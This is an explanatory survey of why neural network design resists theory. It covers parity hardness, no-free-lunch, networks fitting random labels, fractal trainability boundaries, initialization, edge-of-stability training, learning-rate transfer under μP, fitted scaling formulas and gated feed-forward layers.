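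Some tasks are easy to describe but hard to learn. In a parity task, the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs in a hidden subset are on. A fairly small network can compute this, but with 40 inputs there are about a trillion subsets, and the average gradient contains almost no information about which one is right. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn parity in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) conclude that practical tasks must have some property that parity lacks, and that an explanation of successful training that would apply to any task must be incomplete.

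Deep linear networks can't reveal this property because they can't represent parity. Furman and colleagues therefore studied tree-shaped networks that can represent parity, and proved that these have no poor local minima under a condition on the weights. Parity is difficult because of plateaus. With n inputs, moving away from a half-learned solution in the direction of escape lowers the loss only in proportion to the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. For 40 inputs, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 0.1²⁰, which is far too little for gradient descent to make progress.

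### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that no learning algorithm is best for all tasks, a result called the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible assignment of right answers to inputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. For two classes, this error is ½, the same as guessing.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) considers an algorithm that labels three new images, each of which is either a 3 or an 8. There are eight possible sets of right answers. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets every image right in one of the eight cases, one image wrong in three cases, two wrong in three cases and all three wrong in one. Its average error is (0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1)/8 = ½. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same argument by pairing each task on which an algorithm does well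 with another that has the unseen answers reversed, on which it does equally badly.

The theorem also applies to testing several networks and keeping the best, which Sarle advised. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist who follows a fixed procedure for choosing among algorithms is in effect running one larger algorithm. How well that algorithm does on new cases depends on how closely its assumptions match the real world. Testing works in practice because the held-out examples resemble later cases, which is itself an assumption about the data.

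An obvious objection is that real tasks are nothing like a random draw from all possible tasks. If someone labels 10,000 images by coin tosses, there is less than a one in 1,000 chance that any computer program more than 10 bits shorter than the list of labels can reproduce it. So nearly all the tasks in the no-free-lunch average have no pattern. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general preference for simple answers is enough to succeed on all tasks with structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real tasks share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

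This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes general-purpose learning impossible. It is much less useful for choosing a design, because a preference for short programs does not determine whether to use 30 hidden units or 100. A design rule needs a more specific description of the data. Even the error formula for kernel regression depends on how much of each pattern the target contains, which a designer seldom knows in advance. Developers can inspect every training example, but Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

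### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory offers what looks like a way to compare designs without such a description. Its generalization bounds guarantee, with high probability, that

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + a penalty

The penalty grows with the complexity of the family of functions the network can represent and shrinks with the number of examples. One measure of complexity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is how closely, on average, the best function in the family can match random labels on the training inputs. If such a bound were tight, a designer could calculate it for several architectures and choose the one with the lowest bound.

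In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether such bounds could explain the success of real networks. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained standard networks on them without changing the hyperparameters. Inception, a widely used image-recognition network, fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, a smaller version of Inception fitted every random label, and training took only modestly longer than with the true labels.

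| Network on CIFAR-10, without regularization | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

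With random labels, the small Inception network has an error of zero on the training images and about 90 percent on new ones, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. If the penalty depends only on the architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure, it is the same for the true labels, where the actual gap was only about 14 points, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. Rademacher complexity fails because it measures the ability to fit random labels, which these networks do almost perfectly. Uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can change the trained network. It also doesn't depend on whether the labels are true, so it fails for the same reason.

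The two architectures have similar numbers of weights and both fit the true labels perfectly, yet one classifies 86 percent of new images correctly and the other 52 percent. Regularization, a group of methods that discourage complicated solutions, does not account for success on new images either. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) reports that turning off all regularization lowered Inception's ImageNet accuracy by 18 percentage points to 59.8 percent, still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

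A network of ordinary size can memorise labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n examples with d inputs. For the 60,000 MNIST images, this comes to 120,784 weights, about five times as many as the small digit classifier has.

Their experiment does not rule out bounds that use the data. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) derived tight guarantees from validation sets, which are examples kept out of training. By a standard inequality, if a finished network is tested on 10,000 fresh images, its measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true error with 95 percent probability, however many weights it has. This guarantee is available only after someone has trained the network, so it can help people compare finished designs but not calculate a design beforehand.

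### The boundary between training and diverging

Even with the architecture and data fixed, hyperparameters interact in ways that are hard to calculate. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights on random data. He gave its two layers separate learning rates and tried every pair on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, colouring each point by whether the loss diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

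The boundary kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten, until the computer's arithmetic ran out of precision. A change in the tenth digit of a learning rate could therefore decide whether training succeeded. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a boundary that almost fills the plane has a dimension close to 2. Across six experiments, Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. One experiment used a deep linear network, a type whose training Saxe and colleagues had solved exactly, but only for very small steps.

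A much simpler system behaves in the same way. On the loss x², gradient descent with learning rate s multiplies x by 1 − 2s at every step, so it diverges only when s exceeds 1. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a small ripple, ε cos(2πx/λ), and found that this single threshold broke up into a fractal once ε/λ² exceeded about 0.05. At that value the loss starts to curve downwards in places, so it is no longer convex. The slope then varies sharply with x, so a slightly different learning rate leads to a different slope at the next step, and the paths separate.

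Experiments on transformers suggest that the irregular boundary also occurs in larger networks. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found boundaries with fractal dimensions from 1.54 to 1.98 in a transformer with 95,973 parameters trained on Shakespeare. However, he counted a run as successful only if its final loss was low and steady enough, so some of the detail may separate good runs from mediocre ones rather than from diverging ones. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that 48 of 56 learning rates worked on a one-block transformer. Near the edge, working and diverging values alternated, but 56 points are too few to measure a fractal dimension.

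In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) tuned separate learning rates for different parts of a transformer with 50 million parameters. The rates at which training became unstable differed between parts by up to several orders of magnitude and depended on one another in complicated ways. Inside the stable region, the final loss varied much more simply, with few if any false optima. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found something similar after training 1,024 randomly chosen configurations in each of three settings: pretraining a language model, fine-tuning one, and classifying images. Around the best configuration, the average loss formed a smooth bowl covering a third to a half of the search space.

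The fractal pictures therefore do not show that tuning is hopeless. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to display, and he noted that the boundary is not fractal everywhere. But he pointed out that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so designers cannot just stay far from it. The smooth bowl depends partly on experience, because Lourie and colleagues searched within ranges that people would normally consider sensible. Even a smooth bowl can lie at an angle to the axes, and then designers still cannot tune each setting separately.

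### Complexity without opacity

Simon and colleagues argue that complexity, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to a theory of neural networks. Although people often call these networks black boxes, a developer can read the equation for every unit and record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, which is more than scientists can do with most complicated systems. It is hard to work out what these parts do together because each weight's effect depends on the other weights and on the data. Sohl-Dickstein's network has only 272 weights and a one-line update rule, yet for a pair of learning rates close to the boundary, nobody has a quicker way to find out whether training will diverge than to run it.

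## Design rules that follow from theory

Theorists can calculate a good spread for a network's initial weights. They also have formulas for adjusting the learning rate when a designer enlarges the batch or widens the network. These rules save a lot of tuning, but none of them determines the width or depth, and later experiments suggest that some work for different reasons than their derivations assume.

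### Initial weights

Before training, the computer draws each weight at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. The designer chooses its variance v, which is the average squared size of a weight. Consider a hidden unit with n inputs and no bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights are independent and average zero, so when z is squared, products of different weights such as w₁w₂ also average zero. Only the squared terms remain:

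average of z² = n × v × (average of x²)

Since z is as likely to be negative as positive, the ReLU then removes half of the mean square. Each layer thus multiplies the signal's mean square by nv/2, so the weight variance v has to be 2/n to keep the mean square constant. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, the weights' standard deviation is then about 0.044.

With a variance of 1/n, each layer halves the mean square. Over 50 layers it shrinks by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and a typical value shrinks by the square root of that, about 34 million. If the layers are equally wide, the gradients shrink just as much as they pass backward through the network, so the early layers hardly learn. A variance of 4/n causes the opposite problem, because the mean square doubles at every layer.

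Engineers call the 2/n rule He initialization, after a 2015 paper by He and colleagues. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version, 1/(qn), where q is the average squared slope of the activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for half of its inputs and 1 for the other half, so q is ½.

Residual networks need a further correction. If each block of layers adds an output that has the same mean square as the running total and is unrelated to it, the total's mean square doubles at every block, which again gives a factor of 2⁵⁰ over 50 blocks. Wu and colleagues divide the variance of the weights inside the blocks by the number of blocks. If each block has one layer of weights, the total's mean square then grows by a factor of only (1 + 1/50)⁵⁰, or about 2.7.

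The derivation is sound, but newer architectures have made the rule less important. Many networks now contain normalization layers, which rescale the signal. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, study a transformer that also rescales its weight matrices before every training step, so the variance of the initial weights makes no difference. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, initialized the weights of their standard language models with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every layer width, which gives a variance of 1/n only when n is 2,500.

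### The largest stable learning rate

Gradient descent on the loss x² diverges once the learning rate exceeds 1, and the same calculation works for any curvature λ. For a single weight w, the loss is ½λw² and its slope is λw, so one step gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a curvature of 20, for example, the limit on the learning rate is 0.1. At a rate of 0.09 the factor is −0.8, and after 20 steps w is about 1 percent of its starting value. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps w is about 38 times its starting value.

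The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. This suggests a design rule of measuring the sharpness and keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by it.

The rule doesn't work well because the sharpness changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η. In VGG, an image-recognition network, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were extremely small. The limit on the learning rate would be 0.32 if calculated from the sharpness at the start and 0.0009 if calculated from the peak, a difference of about 350 times.

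With larger steps, the sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images, using a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit on the sharpness was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights swung back and forth in the direction of greatest curvature, and the swings grew as the formula predicts. The loss jumped after about 215 steps, but the network kept learning instead of diverging. The sharpness stayed close to 200, and the loss fell over the long run despite many short rises.

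Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate partway through another run, from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising towards its new limit of 300. They also tested gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. If the fraction carried over is β, the limit for the standard version is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there too. A learning rate low enough to avoid the edge altogether makes training slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

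A small example shows what can stop the swings from growing. Suppose the loss is ½λ(u)w², so that the curvature for w depends on another weight, u. The slope with respect to u is then ½λ′(u)w², where λ′(u) is the rate at which the curvature changes with u. This slope is tiny while w is near zero but becomes large when w swings widely, and gradient descent then moves u in the direction that reduces the curvature. The swings die down, and the sharpness can rise again. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyses a simple function with this behaviour and explains why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

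Cohen and other co-authors went further in 2025 and modelled the path the weights take during training. As Simon and colleagues describe it in their survey, which Cohen also co-wrote, the path consists of a smooth average course plus swings around it. The average course goes downhill on the loss plus a penalty for curvature, whose strength depends partly on the learning rate. The predictions closely match the training of realistic networks with several optimizers, provided every step uses the whole dataset.

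Developers almost always train on small random batches rather than the full dataset. Sharpness then still depends on the learning rate and batch size, but it doesn't level off at a fixed value. Theorists also lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. So far, this work has been more useful for predicting what a given learning rate will do than for choosing one.

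### Batch size

The linear scaling rule, which doubles the learning rate when the batch size doubles, has a short derivation for SGD. Two steps with learning rate η and batches of 256 images move the weights by η(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the average gradients of the two batches. One step with all 512 images and a learning rate of 2η moves them by 2η × (g₁ + g₂)/2, which is the same amount. The match is approximate because g₂ is calculated after the first step has moved the weights, but the difference is small if the steps are small.

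Under the square-root rule for adaptive optimizers, the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. Adam, the best known of these optimizers, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In a small batch, most of the gradient is random noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves both the noise and the number Adam divides by, which doubles the contribution of the true gradient to each step. But the same data now provide only a quarter as many steps, so at the same learning rate the weights would move half as far in the useful direction. Doubling the learning rate makes up the difference.

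The random part of the movement also keeps the same variance over a whole run. That variance is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, and taking a quarter as many steps at twice the rate leaves the product unchanged. A learning rate of 0.001 for batches of 256 examples therefore becomes 0.002 for batches of 1,024, whereas the linear rule would make it 0.004.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the square-root rule on transformers. The best setting at one batch size was close to the best at others when they used the rule, but not when they left the learning rate unadjusted. They also extended the derivation to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual version of AdamW, the variant of Adam with weight decay, the weight-decay setting should also grow with the square root of the batch size.

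These rules adjust the learning rate to a batch size already chosen. Choosing the batch size involves a trade-off between training time and total computation. Simon and colleagues explain that someone who cared only about minimizing the number of sequential steps would use the whole dataset for every step, while someone who cared only about minimizing total computation would use one example at a time. Anyone who cares about both has to decide how much extra computation a faster run is worth.

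### Maximal update parametrization

Widening a network also changes the best learning rate. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with hidden layers of 256 to 8,192 units. With standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this range. The best rate for the smallest network gave very bad results on the largest one or made training diverge.

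To see why, take a hidden unit with n inputs and suppose that a training step should raise its sum z. Each weight then has to move up if its input is positive and down if its input is negative. Because Adam rescales the gradients, it moves every weight by about η, however large or small its gradient was. All n changes push z in the same direction, so

change in z ≈ η(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) = η × n × (average of |x|)

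The designer chose the variance of the initial weights so that the starting value of z doesn't grow with n. The change in z still grows with n unless the learning rate falls as 1/n. In the table's example, the inputs have an average size of 1 and z starts at about 1.

| Width | Learning rate | Change in z after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.256 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.096 |
| 4,096 | 0.0000625 | 0.256 |

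At width 4,096, the original learning rate would change z by four times its starting size in one step. Dividing the rate by 16 gives the same change as in the narrow network.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this reasoning to every part of the network so that each layer's output changes by a similar amount at any width. A layer needs the lower learning rate only if it adds up values across the width. A language model's embedding layer just looks up a list of numbers for each token, so its learning rate stays at 0.001. The output layer needs the lower rate, and its initial weights also have to be smaller, with a variance that falls as 1/n² instead of 1/n.

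Attention layers also need a correction. An attention score is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of d numbers. At the start of training the lists are unrelated and the sum's typical size grows as √d, so standard transformers divide it by √d. Training tends to align the lists, which makes the sum grow in proportion to d, so μP divides by d instead.

These rules apply only to Adam and similar optimizers. With SGD, the learning rate for hidden layers stays constant as the width grows, but the rates for other layers change. As Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the initial weights, learning rate and width together determine whether a very wide network trains lazily or richly, and μP keeps the training rich.

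In practice, a designer can tune a small network and use these formulas to adapt the settings for a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the results to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the training run. In another test, they transferred settings from a model with 13 million parameters to one the size of BERT-large, an earlier language model with 350 million, and beat BERT-large's published results. Tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

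Models trained with the transferred settings beat published scores, so the settings were good, but showing that they were the best possible would have required a search at full size. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer, and Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training length. Even so, many developers of openly documented language models have since adopted versions of μP.

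Mlodozeniec and colleagues took the method further by giving each part of a 50-million-parameter transformer its own learning rate, initial weights and other settings. A single set of values for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they transferred both sets of values to a training run with about 600 times as much computation, the separate settings still helped, but the speed-up fell from 2.3 to 1.32 times.

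### Why transfer works

The calculation for one hidden unit covers a single step, so it doesn't prove that the best learning rate after many steps will be the same for every wide network. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first such proof, but only for deep linear networks trained by full-batch gradient descent. Under μP, the best learning rate after any given number of steps approaches a positive constant as the network gets wider. With standard settings, the best rate after one step falls towards zero as width grows, so a rate tuned on a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

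Hayou's result even gives the learning rate itself, without any trial runs, but only for one step of a linear network. If there is a single training example whose inputs have a mean square of 1, the best rate in a very wide network is 1/L, where L is the number of trained hidden weight matrices. With ten such matrices, the best rate is 0.1. The typical difference between a network's best rate and this value shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the network's width, so a network 16 times as wide is about four times as close.

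The derivation of μP has a more serious problem in real language models. The 1/n rule assumes that weight changes push a layer's outputs in the same direction. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in transformers trained to predict text and found that it held only briefly at the start of training.

The reason is the size of the batches. Each update combines the changes from every token in the batch, many of which are unrelated. If the tokens were completely unrelated, the other tokens' combined effect on one token's output would be about √(B/n) times the effect of that token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the number of inputs to the layer. With the 1,048,576-token batches in these experiments and a layer with 2,048 inputs, the ratio is √512, or about 23. The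 theory behind μP instead lets the width grow without limit while the batch stays the same size, so the ratio falls to zero. The assumption holds for a while because tokens tend to produce similar changes early in training.

Once it fails, wide and narrow layers need updates of the same size relative to their weights, so dividing the wide layer's learning rate by 16 looks like a mistake. Kosson and colleagues argue that weight decay corrects this mistake. The standard version of AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηc at each step, where η is the learning rate and c is the weight-decay setting. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηc).

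Suppose the weight decay coefficient c is 0.1 in the network of width 256. If a designer keeps c at 0.1 in the network of width 4,096, where the learning rate η is 16 times lower, the relative updates are four times too small. With independent weight decay, the designer raises c to 1.6, which keeps ηc at 0.0001 and makes the relative updates the same size in both networks. In the experiments, learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with standard weight decay. Several other groups had already found this, but it would make little sense if μP's own scaling were right throughout training.

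On this account, the lower learning rate helps mainly at the start of training, when it has the same effect as a longer warmup, the period of small steps that begins most large training runs. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing μP's scaling with a warmup in which the learning rate rose exponentially. Learning rates could then transfer well, although the warmup sometimes needed tuning and training was less stable at high rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup didn't work.

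Shigida and colleagues also found that the weight changes in their normalized transformers were only partly aligned with the inputs. With full alignment, the learning rate should fall as 1/n, where n is the width. With no alignment, the changes add up like random steps and the rate should fall as 1/√n. They chose the exponent halfway between these, so the rate falls as n^(−3/4), which divides it by 8 when the width grows from 256 to 4,096. This rule transferred somewhat better than μP's.

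### The embedding layer

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) proposed another explanation for μP's success. Kalra and Barkeshli compared μP with a standard setup that divides every layer's learning rate by the width. The two differ in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial weights of the output layer, and the scaling of attention scores. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048.

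The embedding layer accounted for most of the difference. In the standard setup, its learning rate at width 2,048 is a sixteenth of the rate at width 128, although the layer doesn't sum over the width. Correcting this setting made the standard setup match μP on all three measures: how predictable the loss was, how much an error in the learning rate mattered as the network grew, and how low the loss would eventually go. The opposite change to μP produced the same instabilities as in the standard setup.

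Surprisingly, a layer can make training unstable by learning too slowly. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embedding layer early in a μP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and slowing it later raised the loss by less. Speeding it up early in a standard run removed the instabilities.

These results are compatible with most of what Kosson and colleagues found, because the two groups tested different parts of μP. All 16 of Kalra and Barkeshli's combinations divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so their experiment can't show whether this scaling is necessary. Kosson and colleagues removed the scaling and found that a suitable warmup could sometimes replace it.

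They do disagree about weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that their most stable setups transferred reliably without any, and that weight decay alone didn't make the unstable ones reliable. Moderate weight decay made the loss more predictable, but with a fixed number of training steps it also raised the loss that the largest networks would reach. When the amount of data grew with the model, weight decay made transfer more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. The experiments used models of up to about a billion parameters, one dataset and one run per configuration, so they don't settle how much weight decay matters in much larger models.

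### Depth and training length

Rules for depth are less settled than rules for width. In a residual network with L layers, designers usually multiply each layer's contribution to the running total by L^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. Shigida and colleagues report that one group favours ½ because it lets different layers learn more varied features. But Dey and colleagues found that learning rates transferred across depth only when α was 1, and argued that with any smaller α, a very deep network becomes linear in each layer's weights, as in lazy training.

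Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that both values worked, and that ½ gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They also noticed that the code Dey and colleagues published did not follow their own recommendation for one of Adam's settings, but did not show that this caused the disagreement. Shigida and colleagues conclude that transfer with values other than 1 is "not a settled issue".

The choice has a large effect on the learning rate. When the depth quadruples, Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave the hidden layers' rate unchanged if α is 1 and halve it if α is ½. Wu and colleagues derived a rule for convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers in which the rate falls as the depth to the power −3/2, so quadrupling the depth divides the rate by 8. These results can't be compared directly, because Wu and colleagues started from a plain gradient step and scaled the residual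 layers differently, so a designer can't combine the exponent from one method with the architecture from another.

Longer training also needs a lower learning rate. Shigida and colleagues measured that the learning rate should scale as the number of training tokens to the power −1/3, in line with earlier measurements on ordinary transformers, so eight times as much data halves it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead use a square-root rule, which divides it by about 2.8 for the same increase in data, but they also change the weight decay and Adam's other settings. Shigida and colleagues had a theoretical argument for their width exponent but obtained the training-length exponent by fitting a curve.

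### Fitted formulas as a rival

If some exponents have to come from experiments anyway, a designer could fit the whole formula. Zhou and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and tried up to seven learning rates. They then fitted a formula for the best rate:

η = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

The learning rate should be about 40 percent lower for a model ten times as large, and about 55 percent lower for ten times as much training data. The same learning rate applies to every layer.

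For comparison, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model under μP and transferred the settings. They tested both methods on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. All the models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The fitted formula did better at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter models had these scores on two sets of four-choice questions:

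| Test | Fitted formula | Transfer under μP |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 43.51% | 42.23% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 42.81% | 40.58% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the differences are modest but not trivial. They are stronger evidence against this version of μP than against transfer in general. Zhou and colleagues combined the width rule with separate rules for depth, weight decay, training length and mixtures of experts, and a problem with any of these rules could have lowered the scores. The fitted formula also needed a broader set of training runs, and the team did not test it on architectures without experts.

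They also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding layer, the output layer, the hidden layers and the router, which assigns tokens to experts. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the separate rates made almost no difference to the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.32-fold speed-up that Mlodozeniec and colleagues got from separate settings, although they tuned many settings besides the learning rate.

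Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures need μP less. Yang and colleagues had found that attention scores in standard transformers grow out of control as width increases. Zhou and colleagues did not see this in their standard models, which normalize the two lists of numbers that go into each attention score. When they calculated the scores without this normalization, the growth reappeared.

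## How architectures are chosen in practice

Rules for setting initial weights and learning rates apply only once the architecture has been chosen. To choose it, a team usually starts from a published design that worked, changes one component, and trains the old and new versions at a small scale on the same data. Engineers call this comparison an ablation, whether the change deletes the component or replaces it. If the change helps, the team keeps it and moves on to the next component. The team later repeats the important comparisons on a larger model.

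Even these small tests can involve large models and a lot of data. The language model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses 11 billion parameters for each token. To choose the arrangement of its attention layers, its developers trained test models with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. To compare two ways of letting an attention head contribute almost nothing when no token is relevant, they trained models with 100 billion parameters on about 250 billion tokens.

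Testing one change at a time can miss changes that only work together. The network in *TabICLv2* (2026) makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers changed both the architecture of an earlier network, TabICL, and the program that generates the artificial tables it was trained on. The new architecture with the old data did worse than TabICL, and the old architecture with the new data only matched it. A team that started from TabICL and tested each change separately would have rejected both.

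### Gated layers

Most open language models now contain a component called SwiGLU, which came out of a simple comparison of this kind. In a transformer, each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. In the standard version, a list of numbers x goes through a table of weights W, a ReLU, and a second table W₂:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW)W₂

SwiGLU adds a third table, V:

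FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z × σ(z)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. Each hidden unit therefore computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through Swish, and multiplies the results. If the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is 3, the unit's output is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. If the gate's sum is −2 and the other sum is still 3, the output is only about −0.7.

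In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several such layers in a model that fills in missing stretches of text. To keep the number of weights equal, he cut the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048 whenever he added the third table of weights. He then fine-tuned each model and tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Feed-forward layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps | SuperGLUE average |
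|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 72.76 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 | 72.40 |
| Product of two sums, no activation function | 1.960 | 1.648 | 73.81 |
| GEGLU (gate with another smooth curve) | 1.942 | 1.633 | 73.96 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 74.56 |

Swish alone made almost no difference, so the improvement comes from the multiplication. The final loss fell by 0.041, which means the model gave the right tokens about 4 percent more probability on average. Repeated short runs of the same design varied by 0.01 or less, so the difference in loss is unlikely to be luck. The SuperGLUE scores are less certain because Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once. He offered no explanation for the gains and attributed them, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

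*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) proposes an explanation based on how well each type of layer can approximate a curve. With one input and a ReLU gate, an active gated unit contributes the product of two straight lines, which contains an x² term, while an ordinary ReLU unit contributes only a straight line. A single gated unit can therefore reproduce x² exactly between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary network that interpolates it with ten straight pieces of equal width is off by up to 0.0025.

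For a general smooth curve, suppose n units divide the range into pieces of width h = 1/n. A straight piece that meets the curve at both ends differs from it by up to about h²/8 times the curve's second derivative. A quadratic piece can also match the second derivative, which leaves an error proportional to h³. With P parameters, the error therefore falls as P⁻² for the ordinary network and P⁻³ for the gated one, so doubling the parameters divides the error by four and eight respectively.

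Queiruga checked this by fitting a smooth curve with networks of 1 to 50 units, then tried problems with more inputs. The table gives the measured exponents for some of these problems.

| Problem | Inputs | Ordinary network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1 | −2.18 | −3.12 |
| Friedman 1 (artificial data) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
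| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The advantage of gates shrinks as inputs are added and disappears for house prices. In theory, the exponents are inversely proportional to the number of inputs. For the 768 inputs to Shazeer's layers, doubling the parameters would reduce the error by about 0.2 percent without gates and 0.3 percent with them. Text may vary in far fewer than 768 directions, so the real difference could be larger, but nobody has measured the difference this way. Queiruga used Newton's method instead of ordinary gradient descent for the one-input curve. He also acknowledged that the effect may not dominate in large models, because the functions they learn may not be smooth enough.

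In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that gates make training faster. They studied two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel measures how much training on one example changes the output for another. A gate roughly multiplies each kernel value by the similarity of the two inputs, so different examples interfere with each other less.

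Suppose two training examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. The two patterns of error have strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, so the weaker one shrinks a third as fast. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.2, a gate reduces the kernel value between the examples to 0.1, and the strengths become 1.1 and 0.9. The ungated network learns faster at first because its largest strength is higher, but the gated network overtakes it once only the weaker pattern is left. Lyu and colleagues saw this crossover in small networks. In larger ones, including the language model GPT-2, gated and ungated versions with the same training loss had about the same loss on new data.

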